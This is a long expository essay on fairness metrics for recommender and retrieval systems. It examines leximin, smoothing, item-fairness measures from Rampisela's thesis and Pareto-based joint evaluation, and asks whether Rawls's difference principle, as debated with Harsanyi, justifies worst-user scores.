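Leximin satisfies the difference principle because it compares the lowest scores first. It also satisfies the Pareto property. If a change raises one user's score and lowers nobody's, no entry in the sorted list of scores falls and at least one rises. The first entry that differs, counting from the lowest, is therefore higher in the improved system, so leximin ranks that system higher.

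Leximin is the only aggregate of the eight with both properties, but a rule outside the eight that compares minimums and breaks ties by the mean also has both. Choosing leximin over that rule requires a reason to keep giving priority to the second-worst-off, then the third. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) shows that, under standard axioms, leximin follows from two conditions that such a reason might commit an evaluator to. The first is a strong principle of non-aggregation (roughly, that gains to many better-off people cannot add up to outweigh a worse-off person's loss). The second is that copying the whole population leaves the ranking unchanged. Critics call the first condition the "tyranny of non-aggregation", since a tiny loss to one person can then block large gains to millions. The paper drops the copying requirement to allow a compromise.

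### Four criteria for a measure nobody can check directly

Since no survey can reveal the correct aggregate, Diaz borrows four criteria from measurement theory. Content validity means the measure matches the value it is meant to express, which the table of properties is intended to assess. Convergent validity means it ranks systems much as other measures of the same value do. Discriminant validity means its rankings differ from those of measures with a different purpose. Sensitivity means it can detect differences between systems.

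Diaz tested the last three on systems submitted to 24 TREC tracks and on 21 recommenders for each of three datasets: MovieLens, BeerAdvocate (beer ratings) and LibraryThing (books). The main metric was average precision. For each item relevant to a user, it takes the share of relevant items in the list down to that item's position, or zero if the item is missing from the list. It then averages these values over all of the user's relevant items.

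The minimum was not sensitive enough to distinguish many of the systems. It tied all 21 recommenders on all three datasets. In a 2021 passage-retrieval track, it tied 83% of the systems when Diaz scored their top ten results by NDCG. Leximin left no ties among the recommenders, and on the 2004 Robust track it tied two of 110 systems, compared with 54 for the minimum.

Diaz measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Leximin's agreement with the mean ranged from 0.21 to 0.87 across the 24 retrieval tracks and was 0.60 or lower in 18 of them. One system fell from 6th place to 36th, and another rose from 31st to 9th. Leximin agreed with the geometric mean at least as much as with the ordinary mean on every dataset, which supports convergent validity. Its agreement with success at ten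 was less consistent, and in several tracks was lower than its agreement with the ordinary mean.

The recommenders give weaker evidence that leximin measures something distinct. "Leximax" in the table is the reverse of leximin and compares the best-served users first.

| | MovieLens | BeerAdvocate | LibraryThing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,005 | 17,564 | 7,227 |
| Recommenders tied under the minimum | 21 | 21 | 21 |
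| Tied under lower-quartile area | 4 | 21 | 8 |
| Tied under leximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leximin's agreement with the geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| With the mean | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| With leximax | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 systems, leximin and the mean disagreed about 34 on MovieLens, 24 on BeerAdvocate and only nine on LibraryThing. Even leximax, which gives priority to the best-served users, disagreed with leximin about only 17 pairs on LibraryThing. The agreement may be due more to the recommenders than to leximin, because a system with better predictions can be better for well-served and badly served users alike. But on data like these, an evaluator who switched from the mean to leximin would seldom reach a different conclusion.

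### Counting the people who get nothing

The systems tie under the minimum because every recommender had at least one user with an average precision of zero, meaning that none of the 100 items recommended to that user was relevant. On BeerAdvocate, all 21 systems also tied on lower-quartile area, which means that each gave at least 4,391 people, a quarter of all users, no relevant item.

When every system gives some users a score of zero, the systems tie under maximin, and leximin breaks the tie by ranking them by how many users score zero. Suppose 4,400 users score zero under one system and 4,500 under another. If each system's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the two lists match for the first 4,400 places. In the next place, the first system has a positive score and the second has a zero, so leximin ranks the first system higher. Leximin compares the positive scores only when the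 systems have the same number of zeros.

The same reasoning explains a result Diaz reports on the Robust track. Leximin's agreement with success at ten rose to 0.987 when the metric considered only the top ten positions. With this cutoff, a user scores zero exactly when success at ten records a failure, so leximin ranks systems in the same order and also breaks ties.

It is reasonable to care about how many users get nothing, and the mean score can hide this. But the share of users who get nothing is also a mean, with each user counted as zero or one. Diaz makes the related point that leximin and the mean are equivalent when scores can take only two values, and found that on the Robust data the two converged as scores became coarser. This probably contributes to their close agreement on the recommendation datasets.

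The geometric mean instead replaces zeros with a small number, which Diaz sets at 0.00001. This number is arbitrary, but it determines how much priority the metric gives to users who score zero. At 0.00001, raising one user from zero to 0.1 multiplies the product of the scores by 10,000, which has a larger effect than doubling the scores of 13 other users. At 0.001, the same improvement has a smaller effect than doubling the scores of seven other users.

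### Bad service or missing data

A user can score zero despite getting good recommendations, because evaluators usually count unrated items as irrelevant. Each such error has little effect on an average over thousands of users, but the minimum often reflects one, because users with few recorded preferences are especially likely to score lowest.

Leximin comparisons also depend on the length of the recommendation lists. In an experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues, three recommenders each produced 1,000 recommendations for each of 1,500 users. The metric, rank-biased precision, cut the credit for a relevant item by 20% with each position. All three systems scored 0.000 at the tenth percentile, but two of them gave every user at least one relevant item, so none of their scores was exactly zero. A lone hit at position 500 is worth less than $10^{-48}$. Yet if the worst-served user's only hit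 moved from position 501 to 500, leximin would count this as an improvement that outweighs any change for the other 1,499 users. Shorter lists turn such scores into ties at zero, so the cutoff determines whether leximin counts unserved users or compares positions that no one looks at.

Leximin also does not account for sampling error. On BeerAdvocate, if a quarter of users get nothing, the number of such users would vary by about 57 (one standard deviation) between random samples of the same size. Yet leximin ranks a system with 4,400 unserved users above one with 4,401. Diaz acknowledges that leximin is not a statistical measure, because it depends on the worst case rather than an expected value.

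Ekstrand and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the existing users with replacement and recomputing the result each time. This works well for a median or a share but is unreliable for a minimum, since each new sample omits the worst-off user about 37% of the time. It also cannot correct for missing ratings. In their experiment, the bootstrap interval for the tenth percentile ran from 0.000 to 0.000, which looks precise but does not show whether those users disliked their recommendations.

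The shortage of usable data persists in newer work. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) tested whether language models could improve lists by reordering a recommender's candidates. Of 500 sampled users, 92–97% tied at zero, leaving only 15 to 40 with informative scores. The test had almost no power to detect users moving from zero to a positive score, the change leximin would prioritize.

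### Smoothing

Diaz's remedy, smoothed leximin, compares small groups of users with neighboring scores instead of individuals. It adds up the lowest $k$ scores under each system. If the sums are equal, it moves this window of $k$ scores up by one place and compares again. The average over the worst-off n percent, used for new items, corresponds to the first window alone. Setting $k$ to 1 gives leximin, and setting it to the number of users gives the mean. On the Robust data, the ranking of systems shifted gradually from leximin's to the mean's as $k$ grew.

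Smoothing keeps the Pareto property but not the difference principle. Suppose three users score 0.1 each under one system, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0 under another. With $k = 2$, the two lowest scores sum to 0.2 under the first system and 0.25 under the second, so the second ranks higher even though one user gets nothing from it.

Smoothing also fails to help where it is most needed in recommendation data. If $k$ is 1,000 and we again compare the systems with 4,400 and 4,401 unserved users, every window contains only zeros until it reaches the 4,401st user from the bottom. There the first system has one positive score and the second has none, so a single user still decides the result. On BeerAdvocate, smoothing cannot change any of leximin's results unless the window covers more than a quarter of all users, which brings the rule much closer to the mean. Reporting the share of users with no relevant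 item, with a margin of error, would be simpler and would show when two systems are too close to separate.

### The worst-off user of a single list

Another line of work avoids the statistical problem by applying leximin within each list. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023; journal version 2025) observe that the same request can come from people who want different things. Someone who has saved albums by Black Sabbath and Bach and asks for study music may want metal or classical. If $m$ items are relevant to a request, the researchers imagine a user for every non-empty selection of them, $2^m - 1$ users in all. They prove that the worst-off user is the one who wants only the lowest-ranked relevant item. If each item has its own provider, the provider of that item is also the worst-off provider.

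We can therefore compare two lists by leximin using only the positions of their relevant items, starting from the bottom. Suppose one list has relevant items at positions 1, 4 and 9, and another at 2, 3 and 9. The last relevant items tie at position 9, and the next ones up are at 4 and 3, so the second list is better by leximin, even though its first relevant item appears lower.

An evaluator can then record which system wins for each real user and use a standard statistical test to check whether one wins significantly more often than chance. Priority now goes to the worst-off among the imaginary users of a single list, while real users decide between systems by majority vote. A system that improved 51 people's lists by one position and ruined the other 49 would win more of the comparisons.

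On real data, this method produced far fewer ties than the usual recall measures, which count how many relevant items a list contains. It was clearly better at finding significant differences between systems when they returned more than 1,000 items, but not when they returned fewer. That limits its use for recommenders, whose users see perhaps 20 items. When Diaz and colleagues randomly deleted relevance labels, ties increased no faster than they did under average precision or NDCG. They still caution that the method depends critically on complete labels.

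They also prove that some randomness helps the worst-off. Suppose two songs are relevant and listeners look at the second position half the time. In a fixed order, a listener who wants only the second song finds it with probability 0.5. If the system shuffles the songs, the probability is 0.75 whichever song the listener wants, and the songs' providers benefit equally.

*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) uses the worst case more narrowly. Its robustness score is the minimum NDCG over versions of the same query with differently worded instructions. A single bad label affects this score less than it would affect a minimum over all users, but the score penalizes sensitivity to wording rather than neglect of a particular group of people.

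*Towards Robustness* (2025) proposes scoring vector databases, which search for items by numerical similarity, by the share of queries that reach a chosen level of recall. FairRec similarly counts the providers who reach an exposure floor. With the threshold at 0.9, the score largely tracked average recall ($r^2$ above 0.87). At 0.3, it added more information beyond the average ($r^2$ between 0.45 and 0.83). Because the score is a proportion, evaluators can calculate a margin of error for it.

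## Testing the item fairness measures themselves

Diaz found that the minimum gave all 21 recommenders the same score on three datasets, which is a fault in the metric. Such faults are easy to miss because researchers usually compute a new fairness metric for a few systems and report which system did best. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, posted in April 2026, collects six studies that test the metrics themselves, covering more than 29 metrics for items, users and groups of users. The studies of item metrics examine whether any system can reach the best and worst scores, whether the metric always gives a result, and whether it reacts to changes in rank position and list length.

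### Scores that no system can reach

A scale from 0 to 1 is misleading if no system can score near either end. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem non-realisability and finds it in all the exposure-only metrics it examines.

If two users each get two songs from a catalogue of three, the four slots can't be shared equally among the songs. The fairest possible exposures are 1, 1 and 2, which have a Gini index of 0.17. The least fair option is to give both users the same two songs, which has a Gini index of 0.33. This is the worst score any system could get here, even though it looks fairly equal on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the metric so that the best achievable score becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1 fixes this problem.

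Mean max envy, the average of each item's largest envy, has the same problem but no such remedy. Rampisela gives an example with two users and three songs, all relevant to both, where attention to position $k$ is $1/k$. If both users get the songs in the same order, the score is 7/18, or 0.39, the highest possible for any relevance or rankings. If one user gets the reverse order, the middle song has an average attention of 1/2 and the others have 2/3. The middle song's envy is then 1/6 and the others' is 0, so the score is 1/18, or 0.06, the lowest possible when all three songs are relevant to both users. Nobody has found a general formula for the best and worst rankings, and trying every possible set of lists is impractical on real data.

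The lower limit of 1/18 applies only to fixed lists, because randomizing the order removes all envy. The example therefore shows a difficulty in applying the metric to ordinary recommenders, which produce one list per user.

### Undefined, always fair or insensitive

The item studies identify several other problems, most of which do not affect the envy metric.

| Problem | Example | Does it affect mean max envy? |
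|---|---|---|
| Undefined | Dividing an item's impact by its impact under random order fails if nobody wants the item | No |
| Always fair | FairRec's exposure floor rounds down to zero when items outnumber slots, so every item is satisfied | No |
| Ignores quantity | Counting the items shown at least once treats one showing like 1,000 | No |
| Ignores list length | A metric computed from the full ranking gives the same score for lists of one and ten | No |
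| Ignores the last position | An attention formula gives the tenth item in a list of ten a weight of zero | No |
| Needs the relevance of unshown items | The score changes if a user would have liked an item they never saw | Yes, although the thesis says no |

Undefined scores are common in practice. Saito and Joachims measure how many items are better or worse off than under random order. These measures were undefined for every recommender on all four datasets tested, because each dataset contained items that no test user wanted. Rampisela fixed this by leaving those items out and rearranging the formula to avoid division.

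The thesis appears to misclassify mean max envy in the last row. Suppose Ann and Ben each see only a folk song, and neither sees a jazz song. If neither would like the jazz song, its envy is zero. If Ann would like it, its envy is positive, because it would gain a listener by taking over the folk song's positions. The envy score therefore depends on Ann's opinion of a song she never saw.

Unrated items usually count as irrelevant, so an item with no recorded audience has no envy, however many people would have enjoyed it. Items that earlier systems neglected are among the most likely to lack records, so missing data can hide the unfairness the metric is meant to detect. The thesis also describes mean max envy as one of the metrics least affected by missing relevance data, and that advice is based on the same mistake.

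### Agreement between metrics

In the 2024 study, Rampisela compared nine metrics that combine exposure with relevance, six that measure relevance alone and five that measure exposure alone. The four datasets covered music (Last.fm), beauty products (Amazon), short videos (QK-video) and films (MovieLens), and each had between 1,054 and 49,378 users. Rampisela scored four recommenders on each dataset, before and after a re-ranking step that moved less-exposed items up within each user's top 25. This gave eight systems per dataset, all judged on lists of ten items.

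The system with the most relevant recommendations was almost never the one with the most even exposure. The combined metrics fell into three groups. Three metrics ranked systems much as the relevance metrics did, with Kendall's tau between 0.57 and 1. Mean max envy was one of four that ranked systems mostly as the exposure metrics did. Its tau with the exposure metrics was between 0.5 and 1, except for one metric on Last.fm, and its tau with the relevance metrics was between −0.79 and −0.14. The third group, the shares of better-off and worse-off items, followed no consistent pattern.

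Rampisela concludes that no combined metric reliably reflects both relevance and fairness, and that exposure metrics can replace mean max envy because they are faster and lead to similar conclusions. The conclusions may be similar because an item's largest envy is often directed at one of the most widely shown items, so envy tends to fall when a system shows those items less.

However, the choice of systems may account for much of the agreement. Half of them came from a re-ranker that reduced relevance to make exposure more even, and none was designed to reduce envy. The two kinds of metric can produce opposite results. Suppose Ann likes only a folk song, Ben likes only a jazz song, and each is recommended one song. If Ann gets the jazz song and Ben gets the folk song, the songs have equal exposure, but each would gain a listener if they swapped places.

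### Why the envy scores were so small

Mean max envy never exceeded 0.004 on any of the four datasets, although its theoretical range has no upper limit. Four other combined metrics were similarly close to zero. On Last.fm, two systems that differed by about 0.16 in NDCG and 0.14 in an exposure metric differed by no more than 0.001 in these scores. A reader could easily conclude that both systems are almost perfectly fair.

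The unit of measurement is part of the explanation, because the version of mean max envy that Rampisela tested divides impact by the number of users. With about 1,859 users on Last.fm, a score of 0.001 means the average artist would gain roughly two first-place showings to interested listeners (between one and three, allowing for rounding) by taking over another artist's positions. The average artist had only about five interested listeners in the test data, so this is substantial envy. Multiplying the scores by the number of users would make them easier to read without changing the ranking of systems.

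Researchers simulated 1,000 users and 10,000 items, with each item wanted by one user, to test whether the metrics respond to large improvements. At first, everyone received the same ten items, which only one user wanted. They then replaced one item per list at a time until every user had ten relevant items that nobody else received. Relevance and exposure metrics moved from about their worst scores to their best, while mean max envy stayed below 0.0015.

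Its formula shows why it changed so little. At the start, almost every item would gain a first-place showing to its one interested user by taking over the top item's positions. Its envy is therefore 1 divided by 1,000 users, or 0.001. At the end, each item reaches the right person, but the item in tenth place still envies the one in first place. The average over the ten positions is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) \approx 0.0007$$

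Replacing useless lists with perfect ones reduces mean max envy by only 29%. Shuffling each user's ten items would then remove the remaining envy without changing which items anyone sees. For systems with fixed lists, much of the score can come from the order of items within good lists.

Rampisela also tested sensitivity to rank by scoring positions 1–5 of one recommender's lists, then 2–6, and so on down to 5–9. Relevance fell and exposure became more even, as expected. The combined metrics changed much less, in some cases only a hundredth as much. Mean max envy improved slightly further down the lists, so by this metric the less relevant recommendations were fairer.

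Computing this metric took about 30 minutes on the larger datasets, while most of the others took less than a minute. It compares every item with every other, which makes about 96 million ordered pairs for the 9,821 films. According to the thesis, splitting the work between processors would reduce the time.

### Distance to the Pareto frontier

The 2024 study advises evaluators to measure relevance and fairness separately. This leaves open which system to choose when one is more relevant and another is fairer. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (2025) proposes a way to combine the two scores, which works as follows:

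1. Choose a relevance metric and an exposure metric.
2. Use the test data to build the most relevant lists possible.
3. Change the lists step by step to make exposure more even, with as little loss of relevance as possible, until it is as even as it can be.
4. Plot the resulting pairs of scores. They form a Pareto frontier, where neither score can improve without lowering the other.
5. Choose a reference point on the frontier, such as its midpoint, and rank systems by how close they come to it.

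A parameter $\alpha$ sets the reference point, and setting it to 0.5 gives relevance and fairness equal weight. The method requires metrics with known best and worst scores, so mean max envy is unsuitable. On six datasets, Rampisela found 12 suitable pairs of metrics. No existing metric, single or combined, ranked systems similarly enough to the new method to replace it.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues tested the method further in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (October 2026), using four recommenders and three re-rankers on six datasets. They compared their frontier with the true one, which they found by trying every possible solution, and tested different distance measures and values of $\alpha$. They also scored artificial recommendations. They conclude that the method is more robust than existing combined metrics, which disagreed with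 it more on larger datasets and when relevance was measured by metrics that depend on rank order.

They also argue that a simple average of the two scores can mislead. In their example, system A averages 0.55 and system C averages 0.50, but C is closer to the midpoint of the frontier, at a distance of 0.376 compared with 0.582 for A. A's higher average is misleading only if the midpoint is the right goal. Someone who accepts a large loss of relevance for a larger gain in fairness could reasonably prefer A.

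Ranking systems by distance from a reference point, unlike averaging their scores, can also penalize a system for being fairer. Suppose the reference point is 0.8 for both relevance and fairness, and two systems each have a relevance of 0.2. If their fairness scores are 0.8 and 0.9, their straight-line distances from the reference point are 0.600 and 0.608. The second system ranks lower only because its fairness is above 0.8. Counting only shortfalls from the reference point would avoid this penalty.

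### Groups and individuals

*Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compares fairness scores for individual users with scores for groups of users, using eight recommenders and three datasets. In one example, a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546, and a group of 901 had 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the two groups and 0.446 across all 912 individuals.

The gap is partly due to scale, because the Gini index of two values cannot exceed 0.5, whereas for 912 values it can approach 1. But doubling the group score to correct for this gives only 0.074. Most of the inequality was within the groups, and averaging removed it. Across the experiments, group scores tended to hide differences between individuals however the researchers grouped the users, and no group metric consistently ranked systems in the same order as an individual metric.

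Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can be compatible goals even though these scores disagree. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) argues that the apparent conflict comes mainly from applying the measures bluntly, not from opposed principles. Evaluators have a reason to compare group averages when they want to detect discrimination against a group, and to look at individuals when they want to find badly served people.

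### A well-behaved metric can reward the wrong outcome

One of the metrics that the thesis recommends is easy to compute, uses its whole range and responds to every change, yet can give its best score to a bad result. This metric is the version of individual fairness disparity that multiplies exposure by relevance. It computes this product for every item and user, then averages the squared differences between items for each user. A lower score counts as fairer.

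Suppose Ann likes two of five songs and the system has two slots to fill for her. If it shows her two songs she dislikes, every product is zero, so the products don't differ and the score is 0, the best possible. If it shows her the two songs she likes, their products are 1 and 0.63, the other three are zero, and the rescaled score is 1, the worst possible. In the simulation with 1,000 users, this metric rated the useless lists as the fairest and the perfect lists as the least fair.

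Rampisela noticed this behavior in 2024 and wrote that a healthy metric should do the opposite. The later guidelines still list the rescaled version among the better choices because it is stable, works with incomplete data and uses its full range. These properties are useful, but they don't make up for a score that improves when the recommendations get worse.

The guidelines' other main suggestion is to measure the shares of items that are at least 10% better or worse off than under random order. These shares have a clearer meaning, but they measure less than their names imply. On Last.fm, an artist with five interested listeners would have an expected impact of about 0.005 under random order, before dividing by the number of users. One appearance in tenth place on an interested listener's list gives 0.1. So for any artist with up to 87 interested listeners, being "better off" just means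 being recommended to at least one of them. This probably explains why the two shares add up to 100% for every system on all four datasets.

By this measure, between 71% and 99% of the items that somebody wanted were worse off than under random order. The number of items that reached nobody who wanted them is useful, but the comparison with random order makes the harm sound greater than it is, because shuffling the catalogue would have given the typical Last.fm artist only about a 1 in 60 chance of reaching any of its five interested listeners.

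## What the scores leave out of Rawls and of fair division

A metric can use its whole range and respond to every change, yet still fail to express the principle it is named after. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) divides any principle of distribution into a measure, the kind of benefit that counts, and a rule for distributing that benefit. Recommender researchers have kept something close to Rawls's rule but replaced his measure, and they apply the rule in a setting he did not write it for.

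### The difference principle and a worst-user score

Rawls wrote the difference principle for the "basic structure" of society: the constitution, property law, the organization of the economy, the family, and the way these together assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. He chose this subject because these institutions shape people's prospects and ambitions from birth and nobody can opt out of them. Firms, churches and universities must respect the limits that just institutions set (a university may not discriminate, for example), but the difference principle does not apply to how they run their affairs. Rawls warned against assuming that a principle suited to the basic structure also suits an association within it.

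Rawls also set aside what he called allocative justice, the problem of dividing a fixed stock of goods among people who have known preferences and did nothing to produce the goods. He asked instead how to set the rules of a productive society so that whatever distribution results from following them is acceptable. One of his examples is the basketball draft, which gives the weakest teams first pick of new players and so keeps the league competitive from year to year. A platform that divides 10,000 slots among 5,000 songs faces a problem much closer to the allocative one. The match is imperfect, because artists help to produce what the platform offers. But a minimum computed from one day's lists judges a distribution by itself, and Rawls thought nobody could judge a distribution without knowing what people had earned under the rules.

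Maximin also ignores the priority that Rawls gave to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Fair opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class of origin. Suppose a job site can choose between two systems, and the numbers stand for each person's prospects of suitable work:

| | Dan (wealthy family) | Eve (poor family, as able and willing as Dan) | Cleo (less qualified) | Lowest |
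|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Maximin selects A because of Cleo's 0.40, but Rawls's ordering selects B. Only B gives Dan and Eve equal prospects, and under that ordering a gain for the worst-off cannot justify an exception to fair opportunity.

Rawls compared people by the primary goods they can expect over a complete life: basic rights and liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers of offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He left out how far people satisfy their preferences, since citizens disagree about what makes a life good but can agree on what everyone needs to pursue one. Summed relevance and NDCG estimate preference satisfaction, which he excluded. Multiplying Ben's ratings by ten can therefore change who is worst off under the recommender formula without changing his income.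 Exposure is closer to a primary good when it leads to earnings, though a seller's exposure on one site may reveal little about what the seller earns elsewhere.

Rawls's least advantaged are an income class, not the single worst-off person. Taking the minimum over demographic groups doesn't fully restore his principle either, because in its simplest form it does not define that class by race or gender. Maximin does match Rawls's view that "the least advantaged" are not fixed people, but whoever is worst off under a given scheme, even if others would be worst off under a different one.

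Unlike a minimum score, the difference principle has a benchmark. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that Rawls saw fair cooperation as reciprocity, with equal division as the implicit point of comparison. Rawls contrasted this with arrangements that merely improve on everyone's present position in an unjustly unequal society. FairRec's exposure loss measures what each provider loses relative to top-k lists, so its baseline is the existing unequal distribution. Saito and Joachims's requirement that no item do worse than under random order is closer to Rawls in this respect, because random order gives every item equal exposure.

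Reciprocity also makes it less clear that leximin is the Rawlsian way to break maximin's ties. Suppose Ann and Ben can have utilities of 4 and 5, or of 4 and 9. Leximin ranks 4 and 9 higher. But Rawls later wrote that inequalities are impermissible unless they benefit the least advantaged, and Ben's extra 4 does not benefit Ann. However, Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, notes that where a more specific principle was necessary, Rawls favored leximin's procedure of comparing the second-worst-off, then the third. Rawls's writings therefore give some support both for and against using leximin.

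### The veil of ignorance and the maximin rule

Some computer scientists instead derive the formula from Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. Diaz presents the difference principle as the rational choice of someone who does not know which utility they will receive and therefore wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns this reasoning into a game in which a player called the Dæmon designs a world and an Angel then makes the Dæmon live in it as the worst-off inhabitant. The Dæmon's best strategy is to maximize the lowest utility.

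Cousins then weakens the Angel, who must now choose a lottery over inhabitants from a permitted set $W$. The Dæmon solves

$$\max_{s} \; \min_{w \in W} \; \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the utility of inhabitant $i$ and $w_i$ is the chance of becoming that person. If $W$ contains every lottery, this is maximin. If it contains only the lottery with equal chances, it is the average. Suppose one world has utilities of 2, 9 and 10, and another has 5, 4 and 5. An unrestricted Angel makes the second world better, by 4 to 2. An Angel who can put at most half the probability on any one person makes the first better, by 5.5 to 4.5. The veil alone therefore does not lead to maximin, because the result depends on how hostile an Angel one assumes.

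Rawls did not want the difference principle to rest on this kind of argument. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the maximin criterion of equity and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and said his reasons for the criterion were independent of the rule. He later blamed his exposition in *A Theory of Justice* for the widespread belief that his case depended on an extreme aversion to uncertainty.

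In Rawls's later account, the maximin rule has a limited role. It helps people behind the veil of ignorance compare his two principles, taken together, with the principle of average utility. Rawls thought this caution reasonable because the people choosing have no reliable probabilities. His principles also guarantee everyone a quite satisfactory position, while average utility might allow a society to restrict a weak minority's religious freedom for the majority's benefit. He did not use the rule to compare the difference principle with a version of average utility that includes a social minimum.

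These conditions rarely hold for recommendations. A platform can estimate from its records how often users get poor lists, and people can accept a dull evening's viewing. The veil of ignorance therefore gives little support to maximizing the lowest NDCG on a film site. A job site that hides every suitable vacancy from someone comes closer to meeting the conditions.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, attacked both the rule and the principle. He objected to the rule by imagining someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious one there and an excellent one in Chicago. A follower of maximin would have to refuse the better job because the plane to Chicago might crash, however unlikely that is.

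Harsanyi used two cases to argue against the difference principle. In the first, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. In the second, a surplus can pay either for advanced teaching for a gifted mathematics student or for training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. Harsanyi argued that the principle requires giving the resource to the worse-off person in both cases, no matter how small that person's gain or how large the other person's loss.

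His alternative keeps the veil but gives the person choosing the same chance, $1/n$, of being each of the $n$ members of society. Someone who maximizes expected utility then ranks societies by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

which is the average. In Harsanyi's view, people who choose by maximin act as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and nothing justifies that probability.

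Rawls defended his priority for the worst-off as a way of treating people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to does not use them as a means. If it did, he added, sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one would be a worse offense.

Rawls answered the examples by saying that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He did not intend it for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students. Harsanyi, who quotes the reply in a postscript, called it "singularly inept". He pointed out that a country must also decide whether to favor the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a choice that can affect several hundred thousand people. He asked how many people must be affected before a different morality applies.

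Harsanyi is right if "macro" means "involving many people", but Rawls's account of the basic structure distinguishes kinds of institution, and an association with a billion users is still an association. Harsanyi's national examples are harder to dismiss, since public budgets belong to society's main institutions. However, they identify the worst-off by illness or disability, whereas Rawls identified them by income, among citizens he assumed able to cooperate normally over a complete life. This reply postpones the claims of people who are ill or disabled, whom many readers would expect a principle about the worst-off to protect.

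Neither part of Rawls's defense applies to the recommender formula, which compares the utilities of individuals within one firm's product. That is close to the use of maximin that Harsanyi attacked and Rawls disowned. The sacrifice can also be large, as it was in Do and colleagues' Twitter test, and anyone who would accept such losses for the sake of the worst-off tenth has to answer Harsanyi's objection without help from Rawls.

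Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation to average utility in fields such as the theory of income tax, where it requires less detailed knowledge of people's utilities. That advantage does not apply here, because an evaluator who already has a score for every user can compute the average as easily as the minimum.

### Applying Rawls to a single algorithm

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, acknowledges that Rawls wrote about society as a whole but applies the difference principle to individual algorithms. Companies help to shape society, so it cannot be just if only governments follow Rawls's principles. This is a good reason to think that companies have duties of justice, but it does not show that each company must do the most it can for its own worst-off customers. A company might instead do its part by paying taxes and obeying labor and discrimination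 law, while public institutions look after the overall distribution.

Buijsman's examples show what a more faithful application of Rawls would measure. In a study of mortgage applications, a fairness adjustment reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4% to 1.46%, and approvals for Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But false positives, meaning loans that borrowers cannot repay, rose by 362% overall. Buijsman considers the adjustment unjust unless Black applicants end up better off in the long run, after accounting for defaults. In medical diagnosis, missed diseases probably do more harm than false alarms, so missed diseases are the errors to compare between groups.

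In the medical case, the worst-off could be the sickest patients or the people who are worst off in society generally, and Buijsman considers the latter a better fit with Rawls. By that standard, the lowest NDCG is the wrong measure because it identifies the worst-off by their score, which measures how well a list matches past behavior rather than what the list does for someone's life. A platform that followed Buijsman would look at its effects on people with low socioeconomic status, even if their scores were above average.

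Buijsman applies fair equality of opportunity, rather than the difference principle, to access to jobs and education. To assess it, Buijsman suggests causal tests of whether class affects outcomes or, more practically, checks for equal selection rates among comparable people. Maximin would therefore mostly not apply to job recommendation, which Wang and colleagues use to illustrate why fairness matters. Buijsman also admits that developers often lack the information that the difference principle requires. A platform can count clicks but seldom knows its users' incomes or how a recommendation affected them years later.

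In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) say that an evaluator should first ask what purpose the concept of fairness serves in a given setting, then choose the interpretation that serves it best, and only then break that interpretation down into things to measure. They concede that Buijsman's earlier paper relied on Rawls's influence instead of defending the choice of his theory. They also say that Rawls's ideas apply beyond the institutions he had in mind, but give little argument for this. They are more persuasive when they warn against expecting one number to capture a concept. Hiring by lottery, for example, would give every group the same chance of a job but ignore merit, so a second metric would have to cover the procedure.

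Britz's Rawlsian argument about access to information, which Diaz cites, is strongest where people need information for something basic. A person who cannot find out how to vote, claim a benefit or apply for a course has lost part of a liberty or an opportunity. But Rawls required liberties and opportunities to be equal and gave them priority over the difference principle, so the argument supports equal or adequate access more directly than it supports maximin. It supports maximin even less when the items recommended are songs.

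### The doubters

In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) doubts that principles for the basic structure of society can justify metrics for narrower problems. Software that predicts reoffending, for example, may do a specific injustice to a specific community. Michelson also points out that Rawls offered an ideal theory, which describes a just society and gives limited guidance on existing wrongs. The alternative is to start with an area of life, such as lending or hiring, list the harms an algorithm could do there, and choose a metric for each harm.

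This argument shows that Rawls's theory cannot justify using a minimum score. There may be some other reason to use one, such as a library's promise to serve every reader, and Michelson does not claim to rule that out.

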